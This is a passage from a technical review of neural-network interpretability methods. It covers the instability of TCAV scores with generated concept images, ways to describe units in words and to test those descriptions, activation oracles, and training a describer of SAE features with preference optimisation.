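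The prompt can also contribute to the style. The Milan study used the same prompt for every texture, changing only the concept's name, and that prompt encouraged "realistic, rich, colorful surfaces". Two generators could therefore share a style because they received the same instructions.

The Milan study did not separate style from other differences, such as what kind of striped object appears. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026) provides better evidence that generated images activate a network differently. It compared 793 photographs of scenes with images that Stable Diffusion generated from each scene's name and a list of the objects in it. In a classifier's late layer of 64 units, 42 units had a lower average activation for the generated images. The number rose to 53 when an older version of Stable Diffusion reworked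 the photographs themselves, which keeps their layout. JPEG compression and mild blurring of the real photographs did not reproduce the whole pattern, so lower image quality is unlikely to be the only cause.

Sen Sarma and colleagues' most dramatic results are less informative. They selected units that were extremely active for a photograph and found that nearly all of them were less active for its counterpart. This drop could come from the selection itself, because a unit chosen for extreme activity on one image will usually be less active on almost any other. Compressed photographs had a similar effect on these units, which fits that explanation.

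### Why the score can jump between runs

Some of the shifts in the table may be unrelated to the generators. The scores varied widely between networks and layers, often with a standard deviation of around 0.4. TCAV scores can be unstable even when all the images are photographs, partly because each CAV depends on which random images are used for comparison.

Wenkmann and Garreau analysed how CAVs depend on the choice of random images. They kept the concept images fixed, repeatedly drew N random images, and added up the variances of the resulting CAVs' components. They proved that, under mild conditions, this total shrinks in proportion to 1/N as N grows, and their experiments with images, text and tables broadly agree. For one layer of ResNet-50, their fitted curve is 7.71/N + 0.10, which falls from 0.87 with 10 random images to 0.18 with 100, and then only to 0.13 with 300.

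The variance of the TCAV score often falls at first and then levels off, no matter how many random images one adds. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to photographs whose derivatives are so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV reverses their sign.

In the two-unit example, suppose we have 50 zebra photographs with three different gradients, and we compute the generated CAV twice with different random images. The first run gives (0.81, 0.59) and the second gives (0.79, 0.61). The two vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.999.

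| Photographs | Gradient | Derivative, first run | Derivative, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.464 | 0.456 |
| 5 | (−0.2, −0.1) | −0.221 | −0.219 |
| 30 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.007 | −0.007 |

The TCAV score is 0.90 in the first run, where 45 of the 50 derivatives are positive, and 0.30 in the second, where 15 are. A researcher would report a strong positive influence from the first run and a negative one from the second, although no derivative changed by more than 0.014.

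Testing more zebra photographs would not help, because all the photographs share the same CAV and the derivatives for the borderline ones can change sign together. More random images would shrink the fluctuations around zero, and enough of them would settle the derivative's sign unless its true value is exactly zero, in which case the sign stays random however many are used. With the real CAV of (1, 0), the derivative for the thirty photographs would be 0.3 and small fluctuations would leave the score at 0.90, so the generator's style created the borderline cases in this example.

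### Replacing the count with a smooth function

*α-TCAV* (2026) tackles the problem at its source, which is that a derivative of 0.007 counts as much as one of 0.464. It replaces the vote of 0 or 1 for each photograph with

Φ(κ · S/τ),

where S is the derivative and τ is its standard deviation across CAVs from different samples. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The number κ sets how steeply it rises, and a very large κ brings back the ordinary count.

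Suppose τ is 0.01 for the thirty borderline photographs. With κ = 1, each contributes Φ(0.7) ≈ 0.76 in the first run and Φ(−0.7) ≈ 0.24 in the second. The other twenty still contribute almost exactly 0 or 1. The score is 0.75 in the first run and 0.45 in the second, so the jump has shrunk from 0.60 to about 0.31. With κ = 1, each vote is also the probability that the true derivative is positive, if the errors are normally distributed and nothing was known about the derivative beforehand.

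The older remedy is to compute several CAVs with separate sets of random images and average their scores. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend this for stable TCAV scores because the variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/s over s independent runs. They suggest splitting a fixed supply of random images into several modest sets. *α-TCAV* argues against splitting. Dividing the supply into five gives each CAV about five times the variance, and the noisier derivatives pull the average score towards 0.5. A single CAV that uses all the images gives the same average score when κ = 1/√(s − 1). For s = 5, κ is 0.5, and the two runs in the example score 0.68 and 0.52.

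If the errors are normal and their size is known, the smooth version's variance is never larger than that of the averaged runs, and it is about a third smaller for a photograph with a true derivative of zero. In practice, researchers have to estimate the size of the errors. Repeated runs don't require this estimate, and they show the spread directly. On bird photographs, the smooth scores ranked concepts almost exactly as the older ones did, so the main benefit is knowing how much confidence to place in a score.

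Neither remedy corrects a CAV that points the wrong way. Over many runs, the smooth score in the example would centre on 0.60, while photographs of stripes give 0.90. With the stronger style and the CAV (0.6, 0.8), every method would give a steady 0.30. *α-TCAV* shows the same problem in photographs of birds. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV computed from all the photographs partly reflects the species. Giving each species equal weight changed some of the scores considerably.

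### What this means for training on the score

RLPO has both problems. Suppose the TCAV scores of its two groups of pictures are independent and each is equally likely to be 0.90 or 0.30, as in the unstable example. The average score is 0.60, below RLPO's threshold of 0.7. But at least one score will pass the threshold in three steps out of four, and the prompt then gets the full reward of 0.90. So the Q-network learns to favour a prompt whose concept may have no clear influence on the class.

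Smooth scores would help with the threshold, since neither 0.68 nor 0.52 passes it. They would help less with choosing the preferred group, because the same group would often still be chosen, but by a smaller margin. A simple improvement would be to score each group several times and skip the pair when the difference between their scores is no larger than the variation between runs.

Style is harder to deal with. A style that both groups share equally can't change which group scores higher, though it can raise both scores above the threshold. But if vividness raises the score for some class, small differences in vividness can change which group scores higher, and the generator can learn to draw more vivid pictures of stripes without making the stripes any more relevant. So a bias that stays fixed in an ordinary generator can grow in one that trains on the score.

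### Which controls would help?

After training, one could score the final pictures again with new random images and with class photographs not used in training. Several such runs would show how much of the score was luck, but not whether the pictures' style affected it, because the style is the same in every run. The usual significance test for TCAV cannot detect this effect either, because a consistent style can also keep the scores away from 0.5.

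A better baseline is a set of unrelated pictures, such as teapots and bridges, from the same trained generator. If their CAV also gets a high zebra score, the stripes do not explain the result. These pictures could also replace the random photographs in the CAV's calculation. In the two-unit example, both averages would then contain the same 1.5 of vividness, and subtracting one from the other would give the real CAV of (1, 0). This works only to the extent that the generator gives stripes and teapots the same look.

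Using several generators would have exposed the problem with "spotted", for which the scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.92. But generators can also agree on a wrong score. For "woven", Flux and GPT-Image-1 both gave about 0.6, while the photographs gave 0.05, so a majority vote among the three generators would have given the wrong answer.

The most direct control is to collect real images of the same concept. The generator is still useful, mainly for suggesting concepts nobody had thought of. Once it has drawn striped awnings, it is easy to find fifty photographs of awnings. A texture without a name is harder to search for, though one can look for photographs that resemble the generated pictures. The photographs should come from more than one source, because real images have hidden regularities too. In *Probing the Probes*, a CAV for "car" also responded to roads and vegetation, and one for "building"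 often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because they show whether there is sky.

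## How are units described in words, and how are the descriptions tested?

A description in words is easy to check. If "bicycle wheels" is the right description of unit 217, the unit should respond to a wheel in a workshop but not to a halved orange. Researchers have several ways to produce such descriptions without training a new model on activations.

### From a unit to a phrase

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, relies on labels that people have already made. Its photographs come with outlines showing which pixels belong to a wheel, a dog or a patch of grass. For each concept, the method calculates the intersection over union (IoU):

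IoU = (pixels where the unit is active and the concept is present) / (pixels where at least one of the two is true).

Suppose unit 217 is active on 200,000 pixels, wheels cover 150,000, and the two overlap on 100,000. The IoU is 100,000/250,000 = 0.4, and the unit gets the label "wheel" unless another concept scores higher. INVERT, a later method, needs labels only for whole images and can combine concepts, so it could return "wheel or orange". Neither method can return a concept that isn't on its list.

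CLIP-Dissect (2023) replaces the human labels with CLIP, which can compare any image with any phrase. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of this idea. It sorts the images that activate a unit most strongly into groups and labels each group separately, which would suit a unit like 217. Each group's labels are the two phrases with the highest average CLIP similarity to its images.

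A plain average has a drawback, because a word like "outdoors" fits most photographs. CLIP-Dissect therefore rewards a word for fitting the strongest images better than it fits the whole collection. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a formula for this kind of score, in which each strong image x contributes

log c(x) − λ log c̄.

Here c(x) is the estimated probability that the word fits x, c̄ is its average over all images, and λ sets the weight of the correction. With λ = 1, "outdoors" contributes nothing if its probability is 0.8 both for x and on average. "Wheel", with 0.6 for x and 0.02 on average, contributes log 30, or about 3.4. The vocabulary can be large (one comparison used the 20,000 most common English words), but it includes a phrase such as "bright lines radiating from a dark centre" only if someone adds it.

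A language model can write the description of what a unit responds to. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-4 text excerpts that strongly activated a unit in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and asked it to explain what the unit responded to. They did this for all 307,200 units. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) applied the idea to images. Its method takes the 50 images that activate a unit most, keeps the 36 that are most alike according to CLIP, shrinks them into a single grid and asks GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, what they have in common.

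Hoang and colleagues tried this on 100 output units of ResNet50, where the class names show what the answer should be. They could interpret 99 of the units, compared with 11 using an earlier method, FALCON. Some descriptions were coarse, such as "sharks" for each of the units for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads. The unit for the tench, a freshwater fish, was described as "people holding fish". This description may be a mistake, or the classifier may actually rely on the people in the pictures.

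They filter the images partly because GPT-4V tended to refuse when it found no single common concept. For unit 217, the filter would probably keep the bicycles and drop the oranges and parrots. The description would then look clean because the images that didn't fit it had been removed.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches for a phrase instead of summarising examples, as DEXTER does, but needs no gradients. It starts with a scored list of ten ImageNet labels, five high-scoring and five random. A small language model uses the list to propose a new phrase, the image generator SDXL generates five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the phrase's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader phrase that summarises the top three. For one unit, the search moved from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting". The broader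 phrase, "table-based exercise", scored lower.

The language model's own phrases scored highest for about a quarter of the units. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search may follow only one meaning of a polysemantic unit. But the scoreboard keeps the lower-scoring phrases, so a reader might notice a second meaning, such as "orange" a few places below "bicycle wheel".

One can also make a concept image first and then put it into words. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, use this route to explain a classifier's prediction for one photograph. Their method, TEXTER, works as follows:

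1. It finds the six units or SAE features that contribute most to the predicted class.
2. It uses MACO to optimise one image that excites all six.
3. It converts the classifier's activations for this image into CLIP's format with a linear layer trained on ImageNet photographs.
4. It returns the three closest phrases from a bank of 130. A language model wrote 100 of them about the class, and a model that reads images wrote the other 30 about the photograph.

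Given a photograph of a cat on cushions, an older method that translates the whole image returned "cushions", while TEXTER returned "whisker spots". But most of the 130 phrases describe the predicted class, so almost any of them would sound relevant. The main numerical test is also circular, because it compares the phrases with TEXTER's own concept images. For ResNet50, the average CLIP similarity was 0.227 for TEXTER, 0.207 for the older method and 0.205 for phrases picked at random.

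A separate check supports the images themselves. For one vision transformer, the classifier assigned 99% of the concept images made from SAE features to the class it had originally predicted, but only 11% of those made from ordinary units. The SAE images therefore contain something that produces the prediction, but this check doesn't test whether the chosen phrase names it.

### Which examples give the best descriptions?

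*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026), a workshop study from Microsoft Research, varied the evidence given to a language model for describing SAE features. It covered features for three image collections: computer-generated faces, microscope images of tissue, and satellite images. GPT-4.1 received some images that activated a feature and some that did not, and wrote a description. In a separate step, it used the description to classify up to 100 new images that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The scores are F1 percentages, which are high only if the description fits most of the activating images and few of the others; guessing gives about 50.

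| Examples shown | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.2 | 64.3 | 63.4 |
| 8 | 59.3 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| 24 | 60.9 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| The most extreme ones | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |
| Random ones from the best range | 65.0 | 69.9 | 71.2 |

Most of the benefit of extra examples came from the first eight. Surprisingly, the most extreme examples were a poor choice for the two real-world collections. The best range started at the 40th percentile of the activating images for tissue and at the 50th for satellite images. One tissue feature that responded to weak staining was most active on empty slides, which are pale but don't show what the feature usually detects. Extreme examples are also less varied, which makes it harder to see what they have in common. Hoang and colleagues' rule of keeping the most similar of the top images did no better, with scores of 63.5 for tissue and 64.5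 for satellite images.

The best range for the faces, which contain few such outliers, started at the 80th percentile. Showing the images in two grids, one of activating and one of non-activating images, worked better than using separate images for faces (59.9 against 56.1), but worse for tissue (67.9 against 69.6) and satellite images (69.4 against 71.1).

Meissen and colleagues then compared ways of choosing images that do not activate the feature. One way was to generate counterfactuals. They pushed the image model's summary of a picture towards high and then low activation of the feature, and had a diffusion model draw both versions. Ideally, the two pictures differ only in the concept.

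| Counterexamples | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random images | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar real images (better of two variants) | 59.7 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Counterfactuals make sense for glasses or hats, which a generator can remove from a face. It is much less clear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water. Even for faces, counterfactuals scored only 1.3 points higher than random images, and they scored lower when another model, Qwen3-VL, wrote the descriptions (64.7 against 66.9). Training the diffusion model also took about three and a half days on four graphics cards, so random images are the sensible default.

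GPT-4.1 judged descriptions it had written, which could have inflated the scores. But it gave Qwen3-VL's descriptions similar scores, so any bias toward its own wording probably had little effect. Meissen and colleagues also tested directions for face attributes with known names. The correct names scored 88.2, descriptions based on counterfactuals 87.5 and descriptions based on random images 85.2. The lower scores for SAE features could mean that the descriptions are worse, or that many features have no short name.

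Showing where in an image the activity occurs may help more. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports early results in which laying heat maps of a model's attention over the example images typically raised F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, by about 0.2. A heat map could direct the language model to the wheel while leaving the street visible. Cropping the image would also direct it to the wheel but would remove the street. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that one competing method produced vague phrases such as "various perched creatures" because its crops were unrecognisable.

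### Predicting activations from a description

The best-known automated test for language models is simulation, in which a second model reads a unit's description and a text, then predicts the unit's activation at every word or word-piece. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions from OpenAI's project scored at least 0.8. They also note that a high score may partly reflect the second model's skill at spotting patterns.

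Detection requires only a yes-or-no prediction of whether an input would activate the unit. Meissen and colleagues adapted this test for images. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates the saving at roughly 150 times for Delphi, a system from the research group EleutherAI that combines detection with openly available models. But the result depends heavily on the choice of inputs.

Suppose a unit fires on 100 of 10,000 images. Precision is the share of the images fitting a description on which the unit fires. Recall is the share of the firing images that fit the description. The F1 score combines them:

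F1 = 2 × (images that fit and fire) / (images that fit + images that fire).

The table compares three descriptions. The last column uses a balanced sample of the 100 firing images and 100 random others.

| Description | Images it fits | Of these, firing | Precision | Recall | F1, all images | F1, balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 500 | 95 | 19% | 95% | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Dogs in snow | 60 | 57 | 95% | 57% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
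| Dogs on snow or sand | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

"Dogs on snow or sand" is clearly the best description. But researchers often test a description by showing people the strongest examples and asking whether it fits them, which measures only recall. "Dogs" would score higher on that test, and "photographs" would score higher still, with a recall of 100%.

A balanced sample hides the same problem. "Dogs" fits 405 of the 9,900 images on which the unit does not fire, but only about four would appear in a random sample of 100 of those images. The precision of "dogs" therefore appears to be 96% instead of 19%, and it looks as good as the best description. Meissen and colleagues balanced their samples to reduce costs, so their scores are probably too high for broad descriptions of features that are rarely active.

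Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scores for such blind spots, using units whose correct labels they knew. In one check, they deleted half of the correct labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the other, they doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. The table shows how often some of the scores fell, averaged over image and language models.

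| Score | Fell after deleting labels | Fell after adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half of the inputs chosen for strong activation | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |

Only five of the 18 scores passed both checks: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. But correlation failed when strongly activating inputs made up half of the sample, as they do in the usual simulation test. That may explain why some OpenAI descriptions with very high simulation scores had fairly low F1 scores, as Huang and colleagues found in 2023.

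Passing is only a minimum requirement, but the results agreed fairly well with those of a second experiment, which measured how well each score separated correct from incorrect descriptions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0, correlation reached 0.88, F1 0.81 and recall 0.67.

The test data can also contain structural shortcuts that make it possible to score an explanation without reading it, as *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) discusses.

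### Generating new inputs from a description

With an image generator, one can also test a description on pictures made for the purpose. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) have SDXL draw pictures of the described concept, typically 50. They then compare the unit's activations on these pictures with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. One of their scores, the AUC, is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the control photograph, so guessing gives 0.5. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD):

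MAD = (average on generated pictures − average on control photographs) / (standard deviation on control photographs).

For output units of four classifiers, the correct class name had an average AUC of 0.98–0.99 and a random class name 0.44–0.49, so the test can distinguish a correct description from an unrelated one. These units also responded about as strongly to generated pictures as to real ones. Inner units may not, since Sen Sarma and colleagues found that most units in one late layer were less active for generated scenes.

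For inner units of ResNet50, INVERT had an AUC of 0.96 and CLIP-Dissect 0.95. MILAN, a captioning model trained on human-written descriptions, had 0.44. INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, which gives it an advantage in this test. MILAN often produced phrases such as "white areas" or "nothing", which are hard to draw. A low score can therefore mean that a description is wrong, or that it is right but the generator can't illustrate it. This could also be one reason scores tended to be lower in earlier layers, where units respond to simple patterns.

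Even with a perfect generator, this kind of test favours narrow descriptions. In the dog example, suppose that the unit's activation is 6 when it fires and 0 otherwise, and that generated pictures behave like the photographs that fit the same description. The average activation is then 1.1 for "dogs" (MAD 1.8), 5.7 for "dogs in snow" (MAD 9.4) and 5.4 for "dogs on snow or sand" (MAD 8.9). "Dogs in snow" scores highest although it misses 43% of the unit's responses, because the generated pictures never include the cases that the description leaves out. For the same reason, "bicycle wheels" could get an almost perfect score for unit 217, although it omits the oranges and the parrots.

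Oikarinen and colleagues trace the problem to the control photographs. Some of these also show the concept, but the test counts them all as negatives. Researchers therefore choose scores that tolerate missing labels, such as the MAD, but these scores can't penalise descriptions that are too narrow.

Hoang and colleagues choose more demanding comparison images. For "golden retriever", a language model first names a broader category, such as "dog", and then other members of it, such as "pembroke". A diffusion model draws 50 pictures with the proposed concept and 50 with its siblings instead. The score is

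s = (pairs in which the picture with the concept activates the unit more) / (all pairs).

One unit in a CLIP model scored 0.984 for "nfl team merchandise" against siblings that included tennis team merchandise. This is stronger evidence for the description than a high score against random photographs, which most sports-related descriptions could achieve.

This test sometimes exposes a description that is too narrow. The unit in the dog example fires on 33 of the 40 photographs of dogs on sand, but on only five of the 400 dogs on other surfaces. If the language model names "dogs on sand" as the sibling of "dogs in snow", the score is about 0.56 (counting ties as half), which is barely better than guessing. If it names "dogs on grass", the score is about 0.97. The result therefore depends on which siblings the language model names, and it is unlikely to name parrots as a sibling of bicycle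 wheels.

### Using the tests to select descriptions

Ji and colleagues reject bad descriptions by testing them with generated pictures. They generate pictures from a description and measure the share that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do, which is in effect the description's precision on generated images. For one unit, "small round beards" scored 0.26 and "curly dense coat" scored 0.98, although both phrases were based on the images that activated the unit most strongly.

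Their average for ResNet50 is 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, but they compute theirs after discarding every description that scores below the initial average. Without this step, it is 72.9%. Discarding low-scoring descriptions is useful for someone who needs reliable labels, but the resulting average is a poor measure of how well a method describes units in general. For output units, where the class name is the right answer, both methods' descriptions had a CLIP similarity to that name of about 0.79. The method also needs a generator that covers the subject. For a classifier of satellite images, the average fell to 75.5%.

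LINE has a similar advantage in CoSy, because it searches for phrases whose SDXL pictures excite the unit, and CoSy also tests the phrases with SDXL pictures. LINE's average AUC across six networks is 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used a different generator for the search, LINE's scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested the labels without generated images. They measured the correlation between a unit's activations on real photographs and how well each photograph matches the label according to SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. LINE had the highest average correlation, about 0.05, compared with 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect. They conclude that LINE's phrases fit the full range of a unit's activations. Such a low correlation is weak support for that, although SigLIP's ratings are noisy and even a correct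 label might not score very high. Running the same test on units with known labels would show how high correct labels score.

Removing the described object from real photographs gives more direct evidence. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image editor to remove a volcano or a steam train while keeping the rest of the scene, and the activations of the units with those labels fell almost to zero. For unit 217, one could remove the wheels and keep the street. The editor sometimes fails to remove the object or leaves visible traces, so a result that contradicts the label may come from a bad edit.

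Researchers run similar tests on language models. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model writes five texts that should activate a feature and five that should not, and the score compares the feature's average peak activation on the two sets. A second test amplifies the feature while the feature's own model writes, then compares the texts with those written when random features are amplified. A description can pass the first test and fail the second, as might happen with the Llama unit that promotes the word "John".

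To score a description of what activates a unit, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing inputs, then combining the two into F1, as Huang and colleagues did for language models. If the unit responds to generated pictures as it does to photographs, "dogs in snow" gets an F1 of 0.71 and "dogs on snow or sand" gets 0.90. Measuring recall still requires checking the description against all the images that activate the unit, including those that activate it weakly, or against a random sample of them.

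## What happens when a model is trained to describe units or activations?

A language model can write descriptions from examples without special training. Researchers can also train a model to write them by giving it directions or activations as input and rewarding descriptions that pass an automatic test. The mistakes that remain after training depend heavily on what the test rewards.

These models can describe either units or activations. A description of a unit should hold for every input, so for unit 217 it would have to cover wheels, halved oranges and parrots. Anyone can test it on new photographs. A description of an activation concerns a single input. When the imaginary classifier processes one photograph of a bicycle, its late layer outputs 512 numbers, and a description of those numbers might be "a spoked wheel in front of brickwork". This description makes no prediction about other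 photographs. Comparing it with the bicycle photograph is only a partial check, because the layer may have lost the information about the brickwork, or it may contain something that nobody can see in the picture, such as a guess about the country.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in 2025, building on work by Pan and colleagues. The oracle reads a few placeholders followed by a question, such as "What is this model's conversational style?" After one of the oracle's early layers, the program rescales the activations under study to the length of the oracle's own activations at the placeholders, then adds them to those activations. Researchers train the oracle on cases where they know the answer, for instance because an instruction told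 the other model to talk like a pirate.

*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, November 2026) extended the idea to an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A small network compresses the activations from all positions in the image into 64 vectors, which replace the placeholders. The oracle learned from about 2.5 million question-answer pairs covering 500,000 generated images. The questions concern both what the prompt specified and details it left to the generator, such as the colour of a letter when the prompt was only "capital letter a".

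The generator takes 28 denoising steps, and Yamamoto and colleagues trained separate oracles for steps 6, 13 and 21. At each step, the oracle answered questions about the finished image more accurately than a similar-sized model that looked at the generator's current estimate of the image. The gap was especially large at step 6, when that estimate is still blurry. This comparison somewhat favours the oracle, which had millions of training examples for exactly this task. A better control, the null-signal control from brain-scan research, gave the oracle activations from the wrong image. Its accuracy was then low, so it was not just guessing from the question.

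Layout, lighting and viewpoint were readable early, while textures, colours and clothing became much more readable later. When the oracle fails, the activations may lack the information, or the oracle may be unable to extract it.

Yamamoto and colleagues also used the oracle to steer the generator. They trained a small set of extra weights in the generator until the oracle preferred a chosen answer, such as "Pencil" over "Photography" when asked about the medium. This training could have changed the oracle's answers without changing the finished images as intended if the oracle had relied on patterns unrelated to the picture. With a tight limit on how much the images could change, 40.6% acquired the chosen attribute, compared with 16.8% for an existing steering method and 16.4% for the model that reads the blurry estimate. With the loosest limit, the figures were 81.2%, 75.8% and 31.2%.

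They then traced the oracle's answers to individual parts of the generator. For a pair of prompts such as "red door" and "blue door", they scored 1,375 components and copied the outputs of the four highest-scoring ones from one generation into the other. The attribute switched in 56.2% of cases, compared with 7.5% when they copied the outputs of four random components. A language model judged all these results, and no person checked its judgments. The experiments also cover only one generator and one training run for each oracle. Still, anyone can check the oracle's answers against the finished image, and this kind of check isn't possible for most questions about what a language model's activations contain.

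### Training a describer on the activations it causes

*SAEExplainer*, from June 2026, describes features across all inputs. It trains a language model to turn the direction of an SAE feature into a sentence, and it tests the sentence by measuring how strongly the feature responds to texts written from it. The training runs as follows:

1. The describer starts as a copy of the language model under study, in the version trained to follow instructions. A fixed prompt contains a placeholder, and after the second layer the program adds the feature's direction v to the activations h at that position: h′ = h + (‖h‖/‖v‖) · v, where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2), the lengths are 5 and 2, so h′ = (3, 9).
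2. The describer learns to imitate existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public platform for SAE features. GPT-4o-mini wrote these labels from examples, and they only need to teach the describer the format and a rough ability to read directions.
3. For new features, the describer writes several candidate descriptions each. Another language model writes example texts for every candidate, and the model under study processes them. The candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces.
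4. The program pairs the best candidate with a worse one and discards features for which no candidate scores high enough or all candidates score about the same.
5. Training on these pairs makes the better descriptions more probable. The improved describer then goes through steps 3 to 5 once more with new candidates.

The rejected candidate in a pair is the highest-scoring one that falls far enough below the winner, so it is usually not the worst of all. Suppose four candidates score 40, 36, 22 and 0, and the rejected one must score at least 30% less than the winner. The program picks the candidate that scored 22, since 36 is too close to 40. The describer therefore learns to reject descriptions that are nearly right, which is harder than rejecting obvious nonsense.

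Step 5 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method whose image version RLPO applies to Stable Diffusion. Let w be the better description and l the worse one. If p_old is the probability that the describer gave a description at the start of the round and p_new is its current probability, the loss is

L = −E[ log σ( β · log(p_new(w)/p_old(w)) − β · log(p_new(l)/p_old(l)) ) ],

where σ is the squeezing function from RLPO's loss, β is a constant, and E averages over the pairs. A language model assigns each word a probability, so one can calculate the probability of a whole sentence directly instead of estimating it from denoising errors.

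As in RLPO, the loss starts at about 0.69. Suppose, for example, that β is 0.1 and training makes the better description 20 times as likely and the worse one a twentieth as likely. The logarithms are then about 3 and −3, so the bracket is 0.6, σ(0.6) is about 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.44. This loss has the same two weaknesses as RLPO's. It would also fall to 0.44 if the better description became half as likely and the worse one 1/800 as likely, and it doesn't take into account how much better the better description is.

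### Results against Claude and GPT-5

The experiments cover two layers in each of three language models. The table compares *SAEExplainer* with the best of four alternatives: an activation oracle, Neuronpedia's default labels, and labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The second column shows how reliably texts written from a description activate the feature. The input test concerns what activates a feature, and the output test concerns how amplifying the feature changes the model's writing. All figures are percentages, with SAEExplainer's result first.

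| Model and layer | Activating texts | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer A | 46.1 / 40.0 | 77.3 / 77.0 | 71.0 / 63.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer B | 54.5 / 49.4 | 84.3 / 86.3 | 72.3 / 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer A | 58.4 / 55.7 | 68.0 / 63.3 | 76.0 / 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer B | 52.3 / 49.7 | 77.7 / 77.3 | 77.0 / 75.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer A | 53.6 / 44.4 | 82.7 / 73.3 | 67.7 / 64.0 |
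| Gemma-2-27B, layer B | 26.6 / 18.8 | 51.0 / 46.7 | 38.3 / 40.0 |

SAEExplainer wins 16 of the 18 comparisons. Claude's and GPT-5's labels both beat it on the input test for layer B of Gemma-2-9B and on the output test for layer B of Gemma-2-27B. Some of its wins are tiny. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 300 features, so 77.3 against 77.0 would be a difference of one feature. The activation oracle did worst in the second column for every layer, but it learned to answer all kinds of questions rather than to describe SAE features.

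The second column measures nearly the same thing as the training reward, so a high score there mainly confirms that the training worked. The output test is more independent, because the reward didn't measure how a feature affects the model's writing. For one layer of Llama, the first round of preference training improved the activating texts by 26%, the input score by 20.3 points and the output score by only 5 points. The describer evidently learned much more about what triggers features than about how they affect the model's writing. In Gemma-2-9B, the output score was also lowest in the deepest layer tested, where the input score stayed above 80%.

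The descriptions became more specific. After the second round, one label had changed from "HTML tags and their attributes" to the opening and closing tags for superscript, and the share of example texts that activated the feature had risen from 0 to 100%. Another test, on 2,000 new Llama features, measured how often features with distant directions got similar descriptions. The rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. This rules out labels so vague that they fit everything, but specific labels can differ from one another and still be wrong.

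### What the highest activation leaves out

One feature in Gemma-2-9B had the default label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". Example text written from this label did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's description mentioned the programming language Dart, two of its software packages, the "Zone" class, and "async" and "Future" concepts. A sentence containing all of these produced an activation of 135.54, compared with the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia, 80.589. *SAEExplainer* presents this higher activation as confirmation that the describer has improved on the labels it started from.

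The record covers only the texts that Neuronpedia stored, so a higher activation is not suspicious in itself. The Dart description identifies something that the vague label missed. But the sentence resembles an optimised image, in which every part adds to the activation and the total exceeds anything in ordinary data. It doesn't show which terms matter, though removing them one at a time and measuring the activation again would help. It also doesn't show whether the feature responds to text unrelated to Dart.

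Rewarding the single highest activation makes such sentences more likely. Suppose one description leads to five texts with activations of 80, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and another leads to five with activations of 40 each. The first description gets the higher reward, although four of its texts don't activate the feature at all, while the second would get the higher reward if the activations were averaged.

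Training can also leave false details in the descriptions. If one trained a similar describer for image units, "bicycle wheels or teapots" could score as high for unit 217 as "bicycle wheels", as long as at least one generated picture showed a wheel. Leaving out the oranges and parrots would not lower the score, just as "dogs in snow" gets high precision while missing many of a unit's responses. The input test catches some false additions, but its texts are also written from the description, so it can't detect a trigger that the description omits. A better reward would combine the average activation of generated texts with a check on real texts that activate the feature.

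### Rebuilding an activation from its description

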